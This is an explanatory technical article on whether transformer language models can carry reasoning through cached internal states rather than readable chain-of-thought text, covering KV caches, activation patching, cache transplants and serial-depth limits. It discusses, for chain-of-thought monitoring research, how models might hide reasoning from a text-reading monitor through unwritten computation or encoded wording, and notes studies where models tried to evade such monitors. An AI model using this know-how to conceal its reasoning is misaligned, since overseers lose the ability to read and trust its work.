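# Computation that bypasses the token bottleneck in long generations

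## How a language model passes its work from one token to the next

A large language model writes an answer one token, or piece of text, at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nearly all of the most capable models are transformers, which can pass work forward through a long answer in two ways. A transformer can write down an intermediate result and read it back. It can also leave the result in the internal states it computes at each position in the text, which later positions can use. Someone reading the answer sees only the work passed on the first way. Safety researchers would like to check models by reading what they write, so it matters how much of the work is passed on each way.

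### One step of generation

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Its *vocabulary* is the full list of tokens it can use. Words are often split into several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model first converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that it learned for that token in training. Each vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, about sixty of them in a large model. Later work on the inside of models relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the vector that reaches it and adds the result to that vector. The running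 sum at one position, which is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, is called the *residual stream*. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so the stream works as a memory for its position. Elhage and colleagues found that the token vectors mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other content.

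Each layer has two parts. One is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. The other is *attention*, which moves information between positions. Attention consists of many heads working side by side. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

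$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key. The head then adds a transformed copy of $r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The keys determine which positions it draws information from, and the values determine what information it receives. In the example, a head at "Tower" can bring in information from "Eiffel", and the residual stream at "Tower" can then contain information about the monument as a whole.

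A position can read from itself and from earlier positions, but not from later ones. It reads the earlier positions at the same depth, so attention in layer 20 uses what those positions held when they entered layer 20. By this route, information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down to lower layers.

After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, including those in the user's question, but generation needs only the distribution at the last position. The software picks one token from that distribution, usually with some randomness, which is why this step is called *sampling*. It then appends the token to the text, the token's vector enters the first layer at a new position, and the process repeats.

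A language model passes only the sampled token back to its first layer to begin the next position. Everything else in the last layer, such as the other likely tokens and their probabilities, stays at the old position. This is the *token bottleneck*, and it limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything.

### What the cache stores

Lincroft and colleagues describe generation as rerunning the model on the whole text each time it grows by a token. That is right in principle, but it would repeat most of the computation at every step. Because no position can read from later ones, a new token doesn't change the keys and values at earlier positions. The software therefore stores them, for every layer, in a *key-value cache*, or KV cache. At each step the model computes a query, key and value only for the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.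 According to *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), the computation per step then grows in proportion to the length of the text. With recomputation, it would grow with the square of that length. The cache takes up memory, however, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the speed at which the hardware can fetch stored numbers limits generation with a cache long before the speed of arithmetic does.

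The cache holds the results of work the model has already done on earlier tokens, such as an association it retrieved, a sum it worked out, or a guess about how the sentence will continue. If an engineer deleted the cache and ran the same model over the same tokens, the model would produce the same entries, apart from rounding. An intermediate result travels "through the cache" when a later position reads it from the states of an earlier one, whether the software stored those states or recomputed them.

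### Chain of thought and reasoning models

The text route becomes much more useful when a model writes out its working, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before it answers. Researchers first obtained this by prompting ordinary models to think out loud, and found that the models then solved harder problems. Developers train *reasoning models* to produce long chains of thought before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reward in this training typically depends on the final answer, so training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to getting that answer right. The model uses the chain of thought as working memory.

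Korbak and colleagues argue from the architecture that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point, because the sampled token is the only way back from the later layers to the earlier ones. They are hopeful about oversight, with reservations, because some of the working for a hard enough task must be in the text. Other working may still be missing, possibly including the part an overseer would most like to see, and the architecture doesn't require a model to use words in their ordinary sense.

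### How wide the two channels are

DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is convenient to measure because the company has published its weights and dimensions, and several experiments on hidden computation use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives the size of the model's vocabulary as about 129,000 tokens. One token can therefore carry at most log₂(129,000), or about 17 bits, and only when the model assigns every token the same probability. In ordinary prose, a few candidates take most of the probability, so the choice among them carries far less.

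The internal states at the same position are much larger. The model described in DeepSeek's technical report (2024) has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers, which makes about 437,000 numbers per token across all layers. It caches far fewer. A conventional cache for its 128 attention heads, with 128 numbers for each key and 128 for each value, would hold 32,768 numbers per layer. Instead, each layer compresses its keys and values into one shared vector of 512 numbers, from which the heads reconstruct their keys and values, and stores another 64 numbers that record position. The cache entry is therefore 576 numbers per layer, or 35,136 per token. At two bytes each, that is 70.272 kilobytes, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues report.

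| At one position in DeepSeek V3 | Size | In bits, at 16 per number |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | one of about 129,000 | at most 17 |
| Residual stream, all layers | 61 × 7,168 = 437,248 numbers | about 7 million |
| KV cache entry | 61 × 576 = 35,136 numbers | about 562,000 |

By this count, a token's cache is about 33,000 times as large as the token itself. A passage of a thousand tokens holds at most 17,000 bits, or roughly two kilobytes, while its cache takes up 70 megabytes. DeepSeek V3's cache is also small compared with those of some other models. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at about 328 kilobytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and about 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B.

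The ratio compares raw sizes, though, and doesn't measure usable information or the amount of hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's compression shrinks each entry about 57-fold, and the company reports performance comparable to standard attention, so most of the space in a conventional cache is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues add that engineers can store keys and values at much lower numerical precision with little loss, which means that many of the remaining bits are unnecessary too. Layers also store overlapping information, because the residual stream carries old content upward and successive layers compute their keys and values from largely the same material. Finally, a later position never receives a whole entry, since each of its attention heads receives only one weighted sum of the values from every position it attends to, often just 64 or 128 numbers long.

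To test what information cached states hold, Xing and colleagues averaged the keys and values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a single vector per text and used it to classify texts by properties such as topic and sentiment. On four such tasks the vectors scored between 0.35 and 0.63, against 0.71 to 0.95 for a model built to produce text representations. They then tracked how the cached states change from token to token while a model reasons, and used the pattern to predict whether the answer would be correct. On a set of theorem-based questions, this method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75 per cent of the time, while the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities did no better than chance. On competition mathematics the two methods were nearly equal, at 64 and 63 per cent. The cache evidently holds information about the course of a computation that can be absent from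 the output probabilities, though crude averages recover only part of it, and not on every task.

The two channels also differ in how many layers can process what they carry. A token's few bits enter at the first layer, so the whole stack can work on them. The wide channel leaves fewer layers for further steps, because later positions can use a result only from the layer after the one that produced it. In a model with about 60 layers, a result computed in layer 50 leaves later positions about ten layers to build on it.

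### Two tools for looking inside

A cached state is a list of numbers, so finding out what information it carries takes special methods. The simplest is the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding, normally used only after the last layer, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the researcher applies the lens to the state at "Tower" in layer 20. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, well before the model has to name a city.

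The method takes little compute and needs no training, but its readings are approximate. The top-ranked token in a middle layer may no longer rank highly in the last. At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, one participant gave a model the series "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly in several layers before the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". Early layers often yield nonsense, so Brauer and colleagues trust the lens only in the second half of the layers. A more basic limitation, they note, is that the lens can describe a state only in terms of vocabulary tokens. It misses both computation in the attention patterns and content that doesn't correspond to tokens, so a reading with no meaningful content is only weak evidence that the state has none.

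A full reading can find "Paris" in a state even if the model never uses it. *Activation patching* tests whether the model does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first, and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt while replacing selected states with the saved ones, and checks the output. When the second prompt is about the Colosseum, the model answers "Rome" without patching. When Lincroft and colleagues copied in the layer-20 state from "Tower", it answered "Paris".

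The direction of the copying determines what such a result proves. If states from a run with the right answer restore that answer in a run that lacked it, they were sufficient in that setting. To show that they were necessary, the researcher has to copy states from the failing run into the working one and see whether the answer breaks. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe models with backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, so damaging an important state can look almost harmless. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum can show where the model represents the monument's identity, but it will miss whatever part represents that the sentence is about a location, because both sentences are.

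The *KV-cache transplant* is activation patching applied to the cache. The researcher replaces the stored keys and values at chosen positions with those from another run. Brauer and colleagues use it on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", with a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots are tokens with no content for the task. Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. Suppose a second question is the same except that it is about someone who died at 60, so its answer is 153. The researcher runs both questions, copies the cached states at the dots from the Mozart run into the second run, and lets the model answer. If 128 becomes more likely, the copied states contained some information about Mozart's age or the sum. The dots themselves are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the shift.

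With a transplant, a researcher can keep the visible text fixed and change only the cache, which makes it possible to tell the two routes apart in a particular case. The question is then which steps of a model's multi-step solution pass through the text and which pass through the cache.

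## What it means for computation to bypass the text

A transplant creates a combination of text and cached states that never occurs in ordinary use. Ordinarily, anyone with the weights and the full text can rebuild the cache. This seems to be a serious objection to the idea of a bypass, because if the cache holds no information that the tokens lack, it is hard to see how it could carry anything past them.

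### Generating text without a cache

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the premise by removing the cache. They gave six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, a single prompt about why the sky is blue. Each model generated 30 tokens from it twice, once with an ordinary cache and once without. Both runs used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

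When Qasim and colleagues recomputed keys and values from residual streams they had recorded, the results matched the cached ones to the last bit in every layer with ordinary attention. They matched because a layer computes the key and value at a position only from the residual stream there, fixed weights and the position itself. The layer rescales the residual stream, multiplies it by weight matrices, and then rotates the key by an angle that depends on the position.

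Recomputation failed for one model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. In 29 of its 34 layers, each position attends only to a recent window of text. The procedure computed the wrong keys in those layers because it used each token's position in the whole text instead of its position in the window. On a multiple-choice benchmark, recomputation without a cache cut Gemma's accuracy from 49.2 per cent to 25 per cent, which is close to guessing. The text determines a token's position in the window, so the error came from the procedure and is not evidence of hidden information.

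The experiment is a limited test because it used only one prompt and 30 tokens. None of the six models has more than 4 billion parameters, and none uses the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek V3, which sends each token through only part of the network. The argument from the architecture is therefore more convincing than the experiment.

Because of rounding, the text alone doesn't determine the exact values in the cache. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that at 16-bit precision, runs with and without a cache diverged every time, even under greedy decoding. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, which affects the result at low precision. At 32-bit precision, the divergence shrank by at least eight orders of magnitude. Rounding errors change the output mainly where two tokens are nearly tied, so they can be present even when two runs match over 30 tokens. But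 they come from the order of the additions, not from the problem, so there is no reason to look for an intermediate result in them.

### Information and computation

The objection that the cache is redundant would apply equally to the chain of thought. Under greedy decoding, the chain of thought is a function of the prompt, and anyone with the weights could regenerate it. Yet models solve problems with a chain of thought that they fail without one, so writing it out performs useful computation even when it adds no information.

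Information theory in its classical form, due to Claude Shannon, leaves this work out because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. One of its basic results, the data processing inequality, states that no function $t$ applied to data $X$ can increase the information the data hold about some other quantity $Y$:

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. Suppose someone has to guess the topic of a message. An observer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the encrypted message and the plain one hold the same Shannon information about the topic. For any real reader the plain message is far more useful. They therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer is able to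 use:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The first expression is the lowest average log loss that any of the available methods achieves when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The second is the improvement over predicting $Y$ without seeing $X$. By this measure, decryption creates usable information, and other computation can too.

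*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same puzzle with a different measure. One example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training method can be described briefly, so classical theory implies that the program learned almost nothing.

One question that Brauer, Verdun and Marks asked DeepSeek V3 was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The words determine the answer, 74 + 6 = 80, but a model still has to retrieve the two numbers and add them. If it has already retrieved both at earlier positions, the layers at the answer position only have to do the addition. For those layers, the cached states contain more usable information about the answer than the words alone do, although the Shannon information is the same.

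Computation can bypass the text when the model derives an intermediate result at one position, leaves it in the cached states and uses it at a later position without writing it down. A reader of the transcript then lacks the derivation. For tungsten and carbon, the reader can reconstruct it in seconds with a periodic table. For a harder problem, the reader might have to solve it again from scratch, or rerun the model and find a way to interpret its states.

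A sampled token can also add information in Shannon's sense. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its working with tungsten or with carbon. The prompt and cache don't determine which it will choose, so the draw adds one bit. In general, a token to which the model gave probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits. The cache contains the outcome only after the model has processed the new token, so the text is the first record of each random choice. The draw doesn't do any reasoning, though, because it only picks among options the model has already computed, and greedy decoding works without it.

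### Reasoning text as state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, start from the redundancy of the cache and ask what a chain of thought is for. They describe generation as repeated calls to one function $\mathcal{M}$, the model, on a growing sequence of tokens:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input and $\oplus$ appends the new token. They treat the random seed as part of each call, so every call is deterministic. Each call can do only a limited amount of work and receives only the tokens. On this view the reasoning tokens are the *state* of a computation, meaning whatever it needs to continue.

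Their analogy is a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to the board in each interval. The person might do several calculations mentally and write only the result, or might use private abbreviations. An outsider who reads the board as an account of the person's thinking could therefore wrongly assume that it is complete or that the words have their usual meaning.

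Levy and colleagues illustrate both errors with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so that 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that appends one number at a time needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how it did the calculation. A different program could compute two numbers per call and write only the second. A third could add ten to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten whenever it reads. It would work just as well, but a reader who didn't know about the added ten would misunderstand every entry.

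Only work that a program leaves unwritten can bypass the text. The program that skips numbers leaves part of its work unwritten, but the one that adds ten writes every intermediate result in a code, so all of its results still pass through the text. A code that hides the meaning of those results is a separate problem for anyone who reads the transcript.

The whiteboard analogy also makes unwritten work seem easier to lose than it is. The person returns to only the words on the board, but a transformer also has all the states it computed at those words, whether cached or recomputed, and can use them to choose the next token. In a closer analogy, each word would have a page of notes behind it that the person could consult at every step. The notes would depend entirely on the words up to that point, so someone with an identical mind could rewrite them. Levy and colleagues acknowledge in passing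 that a transformer's capacity grows slightly with each input token, by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on what the token is. A row of dots would therefore add as much capacity as a row of words, even though it would give a reader nothing to read.

### A causal definition

An intermediate result may sit in the cached states without affecting the answer, so a useful definition has to refer to causes. Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the generated text, $a$ an answer, and $K_S(x, c)$ the cached states at a chosen set of positions $S$ within $c$. Choose a second prompt $x'$ that differs from $x$ in one respect, and run the model on $x'$ with the same text $c$. The effect through the cache is the change in the probability of $a$ when a researcher copies the states at $S$ from the second run into the first:

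$$\Delta_{\text{cache}} = P(a \mid x, c) - P\big(a \mid x, c,\; K_S \leftarrow K_S(x', c)\big)$$

To find the effect through the text, the researcher leaves the prompt alone, changes $c$ to $c'$, and lets the model recompute its states:

$$\Delta_{\text{text}} = P(a \mid x, c) - P(a \mid x, c')$$

Keeping $c$ the same matters in the first comparison because even written results travel through the cache. If the model writes "74", later positions can access it only by attending to the states at "74". But "74" is present in both runs, so its states will represent 74 in both. The transplant therefore mostly leaves that content alone and replaces whatever else the states contain because of the prompt.

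In the tungsten question, let $c$ be a row of dots between the question and the answer, and let gold replace tungsten in $x'$. Gold has atomic number 79, so the answer to the second question is 85. The researcher transplants the states at the dots from the gold run into the tungsten run and measures the probabilities of 80 and 85. If 80 becomes less likely and 85 more likely, the states at the dots carried the metal's atomic number, the sum, or at least which metal it was. If 80 becomes less likely and 85 doesn't become more likely, the states mattered, but the transplant may have just disrupted the calculation. Brauer and colleagues ran transplants of this kind on DeepSeek V3 and found that the second run's answer became more likely.

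Their pairs of questions share one element and differ in the other. Since no two elements have the same atomic number, the two sums always differ. Carbon appears in both questions, so to find where the model handles it, the researcher needs another pair that keeps tungsten and replaces carbon with, for example, oxygen.

The answer may also stay the same, because the question is still there in the tungsten run and the answer position can attend to it directly. This is a third route, and it does not depend on the dots. To test it, the researcher copies the states at the question from the gold run and keeps the dots' states from the tungsten run.

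| Route | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the text | the generated text, with its states recomputed | the prompt | "74 + 6" becomes "79 + 6" |
| Through the cache | the states at the generated text | the prompt and all the text | dots with states from the gold run |
| Direct attention to the prompt | the states at the prompt | all the text, and the states at the generated part | "tungsten" with states from the gold run |

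Replacing the states everywhere just reproduces the gold run. Qasim and colleagues demonstrated this by moving the entire residual stream from a question about Australia's capital into a run on a question about the language spoken in France. Whichever layer they swapped, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australia run. A complete swap therefore measures the total effect of changing the prompt, but doesn't show the route by which that change affects the answer.

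The separate effects needn't add up to that total. Suppose 80 has a probability of 0.9 in the tungsten run, and a complete swap lowers it to 0.1, a total effect of 0.8. If the dots and the question are each enough to keep the probability at 0.9, neither transplant alone has any effect, and the effects sum to zero. If the probability stays at 0.9 only when the two agree, each transplant alone may lower it to 0.1, and the effects then sum to 1.6. Brauer and colleagues make the same point about transplants at different groups of dots. One such test therefore can't establish what percentage of its reasoning a model does in the cache.

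A transplant uses states from another genuine run. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead injected representations of known concepts that the text gave no reason to expect. In some settings the models detected an injected concept and named it correctly. They also showed some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from the text they had received. Content that exists only in the states can evidently influence what a model later writes, but injection experiments don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

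### The definition applied to ordinary writing

The transplant can miss unwritten retrieval when the model restates the question instead of writing dots. Suppose the model writes, "We need the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon." This text names the metal but contains neither atomic number, so any retrieval that happens along the way is still unwritten. When the researcher runs the gold prompt with the same text, the restatement still mentions tungsten, so the model may well retrieve 74 in both runs. The states then hardly differ, and copying them changes little.

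The researcher can fix this by drawing the line between prompt and text later, so that the restatement counts as part of the prompt. They then put gold in both the original prompt and the restatement, and copy only the states at positions after the restatement. The definition works for any such division, and the right place for the line depends on which step is being studied. The restatement passes the metal's identity through the text, but not its atomic number.

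The definition gives stranger results when the model writes a correct derivation after it has settled on an answer. Suppose the model has worked out 80 by the end of the question, then writes "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6, which makes 80." To test whether the answer depends on this text, a researcher can cut it off before "80", change "74" to "79" and let the model continue. If the model still gives 80, it was relying on something other than the written step. If it gives 85, it can follow the text, but it may not have needed the text in the original run, where the text and the earlier computation both led to 80. The researcher can also keep the derivation and replace the model's states at the question with those from the gold run. If a model that gave 85 in the first test answers 80 in this one, the derivation was sufficient too. Either the text or the earlier computation would then have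 produced the original answer, so that answer has no single cause.

One way to separate these cases is to imagine giving the transcript to a different model, which receives the same tokens but computes its own states from them. Giving it back to the same model wouldn't separate them, because that model rebuilds its cache and carries on, as the experiment without a cache showed. If the transcript reads "74 + 6", any model that can add will finish the calculation. If it contains only dots, the second model inherits no progress, so a correct answer means that it did the work itself. A fair test must therefore compare the second model's performance with and without the transcript. Failure is harder to interpret, since the second model may be weaker or may not share a code that the first one used. For instance, if the first model wrote the Catalan numbers with ten added, the second would misread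 them even though every result is there.

Paraphrasing can test for a code of this kind. Researchers reword the transcript, keeping its ordinary meaning, and return it to the original model. If performance drops, the model may have depended on the exact wording. Experiments on encoded reasoning have tested this possibility. Paraphrasing is a poor test for work in the cache, because the model can reread the question and repeat its unwritten work as it processes the new words. Even if performance doesn't drop, the transcript may still leave out most of the computation.

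### How the bypass differs from related phenomena

A chain of thought is *unfaithful* when it misrepresents what led to the answer. Computation can bypass the text without making the chain of thought unfaithful. A model that answers after a row of dots gives no explanation, and a model could truthfully write that it worked something out silently. The text can also mislead readers when every intermediate result passes through it in a code. Levy and colleagues see a conflict between using the text to compute and using it to explain, since the tokens that best support the next step may not best describe the last one. They leave open how serious this conflict is. Training on large amounts of ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense, which would make the text a better guide to the computation than the Catalan example suggests.

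Reasoning inside a single *forward pass*, one run through the layers, is a more limited ability. A model might retrieve 74, retrieve 6 and add them, all in the layers at the answer position, while reading only the question. These steps don't appear in the text either, but no later position continues from an unfinished result, and copying different states into the dots would have no effect. The cache lets work begun at one dot continue at the next, in a higher layer.

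Some experimental designs, which Levy and colleagues mention as an alternative medium for state, feed a vector back into the first layer in place of a sampled token. This removes the token bottleneck instead of working around it, and breaks the link between text and cache that gave rise to the puzzle. A standard transformer can rebuild its states from the transcript alone, but a model with one of these designs could not do so if an engineer deleted the vectors along with the cache.

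## How many steps a model can take without writing a token

Unwritten work can continue from one position to the next, but each time it moves on it also moves at least one layer up, and eventually the layers run out. Korbak and colleagues rely on this limit when they argue that long reasoning has to pass through the text. Their argument has four premises:

1. A later position reads a cached state at the layer where the earlier position stored it, and what it reads can affect only that layer's output and the layers above.
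2. The number of layers is fixed.
3. Only the sampled token returns to the first layer.
4. People can read the tokens.

The premises about the cache, the layers and the sampled token describe the design of a standard transformer. This design limits the model's *serial depth*, the number of steps it can take in a row when each step needs the result of the one before. Only experiments can show whether people can read the tokens, because that depends on how training shapes a model's writing.

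### Four layers and three positions

A toy transformer has four layers, each of which can do one table lookup. The table maps each number from 0 to 99 to another number, in no particular order. The model starts from 58, looks it up, looks up the result, and so on. Each lookup needs the result of the one before it, and no formula lets the model skip ahead.

At position 1, which holds the number 58, the four layers do four lookups. Position 2 can't start where position 1 stopped, because each layer can read position 1 only as it was on entering that layer. In layer 1, position 2 reads the state before any lookup. In layer 2, it can read the first result and do the second lookup, which position 1 has already done. By layer 4, it can read the third result and do the fourth lookup. No attention head can read position 1's fourth result, because it exists only above the last layer.

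The model can do the first lookup at position 1, the second at position 2 and the other two at position 3, but this saves no layers because every lookup still uses one.

If the model writes down its latest result at each position, the token it samples at position 1 gives the fourth number. That token enters layer 1 at position 2, and the layers there do lookups five to eight.

| Lookups completed by the last layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
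|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Latest result written as a token each time | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Writing a token lets the model take more steps only if the token depends on the result of the earlier ones. If the model writes a dot regardless of what the lookups return, it still gets no further than four lookups. If the next hundred tokens are known to be dots, software can process them all in one pass without waiting for any of them. The same is true of a word-for-word copy of the question.

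One layer may perform two easy steps, while a hard step may take several layers, so the number of steps a model can take varies but is still limited. A commenter on *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that dots can therefore help with serial problems, by reducing the number of layers a step takes. For example, if a step takes four layers at a single position but only three when the model divides the work among several dots, a sixty-layer model can take twenty steps instead of fifteen.

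A model can also save layers by working ahead on several possibilities. If a step has three possible outcomes, the model can compute the next step for all three in parallel, then keep the result that matches the actual outcome. The post mentions this trick too. It soon becomes impractical because the number of cases multiplies with every further step.

The number of layers is fixed in any one model, but developers choose it. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, report that frontier models have about 100 layers, roughly as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. They want developers to build much deeper networks, and their own small language models kept improving as layers were added, up to 128. They also think it is inefficient for a model to put its reasoning into words at every token. If developers agree, the number of steps a model can take without writing a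 token will rise.

### Problems that divide and problems that don't

The model can do the table lookups in only one way. Some other problems that people solve in many steps can be solved in far fewer by a machine that does many operations in parallel.

Suppose a model has to say whether any three numbers in a list sum to zero. Fourteen numbers form 364 triplets, and each can be checked independently, so the model can check them all at once and then see whether any check succeeded. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* discusses an experiment with this task. The model had only six attention heads, but after training it could spread the checks over a row of dots and pick out the triplet that summed to zero.

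Now suppose the model gets a list of shuffles of five objects, such as "swap the first and the fourth", and has to give the final order. It could combine the shuffles one after another, which takes 1,023 steps for a list of 1,024. A faster method combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs up the results until one is left, which takes ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and complexity theorists believe that no method with a reasonable amount of hardware can avoid this growth.

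Theorists state such limits exactly by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length $n$, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$. The gates can have any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

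A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) review this work in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* and note that the equivalent circuits have constant or logarithmic depth, depending on the assumptions. For instance, a circuit whose gates have two inputs needs about $\log_2 n$ levels to add $n$ numbers.

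Finding three numbers that sum to zero is in TC⁰, but composing shuffles probably isn't. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If a fixed-depth transformer could compose shuffles for lists of every length, TC⁰ would contain that whole class of problems. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

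Adding dots doesn't let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰. If the number of dots grows no faster than a power of $n$, neither does the number of gates in the equivalent circuit, and the depth stays constant. Dots can still help with problems inside TC⁰ by letting the model do more computation in parallel, as they did with the triplets.

With extra layers, a model can solve problems that it can't solve with dots. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$ can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. They can also tell whether a path connects two points in a graph. Under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers can do neither. Tracking the shuffles of five objects is a regular-language problem, because a machine needs only 120 states to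 do it, one for each possible order.

A chain of thought also solves the problem, without extra layers. The model writes the order after each shuffle as one of 120 tokens. To write the next token, it only has to read the previous one, find the next shuffle in the prompt and apply it, which takes the same number of layers however long the list of shuffles is.

Longer chains of thought let a model compute much more. If the chain's length can grow as any power of $n$, the model can write out the steps of an ordinary computer program one at a time. Under idealised assumptions about attention, it can then solve every problem that takes polynomial time. It can't solve any others, because a polynomial number of passes, each taking polynomial time, takes polynomial time in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as an example of a task that a model of fixed depth probably can't do in a single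 pass. The standard version of the problem, choosing a sequence of actions whose results are partly random, can be solved in polynomial time, but theorists believe that circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve it.

These theorems all concern inputs of unlimited length, so they imply little about any one model. If a round of pairing takes three layers, sixty layers have room for twenty rounds, enough to combine about a million shuffles. The theory doesn't prove that a sixty-layer model has to write anything down to combine a few hundred shuffles. It may still have to, either because it never learned to pair them or because it can't combine so many pairs at once.

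### Text a model needs and text that comes along

The theory also doesn't address whether people can understand what the model writes. The method for the shuffles needs 120 distinct tokens, one for each order, but any token can stand for any order. Korbak and colleagues still expect people to be able to follow the text, because models learn to predict ordinary language in pre-training. They use the term *externalized reasoning property* for the combined claim that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default.

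They also distinguish a model that needs to write out its reasoning from one that merely tends to. If a model has worked out the tungsten sum before it writes the derivation, it could omit the derivation or write a false one and still get the answer right. A model that can't do the task without writing out its reasoning has less freedom to change the text, since doing so may make its answer wrong.

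Researchers can test how much of a model's reasoning is readable by asking questions about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one kind of test in which a classifier reads the chain of thought and has to tell which prompts were altered. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, then tried to get models to do them while hiding their reasoning from a monitor that read the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models struggled to do the tasks and hide their reasoning at the same time. This is evidence that people can read the tokens when the model needs them, at least for the models and tasks in the study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still expect that a developer could eventually train a model to pass such a test by using hidden codes. Research on encoded reasoning examines this possibility directly.

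Whether a task needs a chain of thought also depends on the model. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to need one as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their internal states. They are also unsure whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think actions that involve planning and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, probably do, but they expect some dangerous actions to require very little reasoning.

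### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a crude measure of how far a model can get between readable tokens, since designs differ in what a layer contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a more exact one, called *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step. They start from the depth of a circuit with simple gates that take at most two inputs:

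$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes the same function, and $P$ is any path in $C$ from an input to an output. The number of gates in $C$ can grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, every function would count as shallow because a huge lookup table could compute it.

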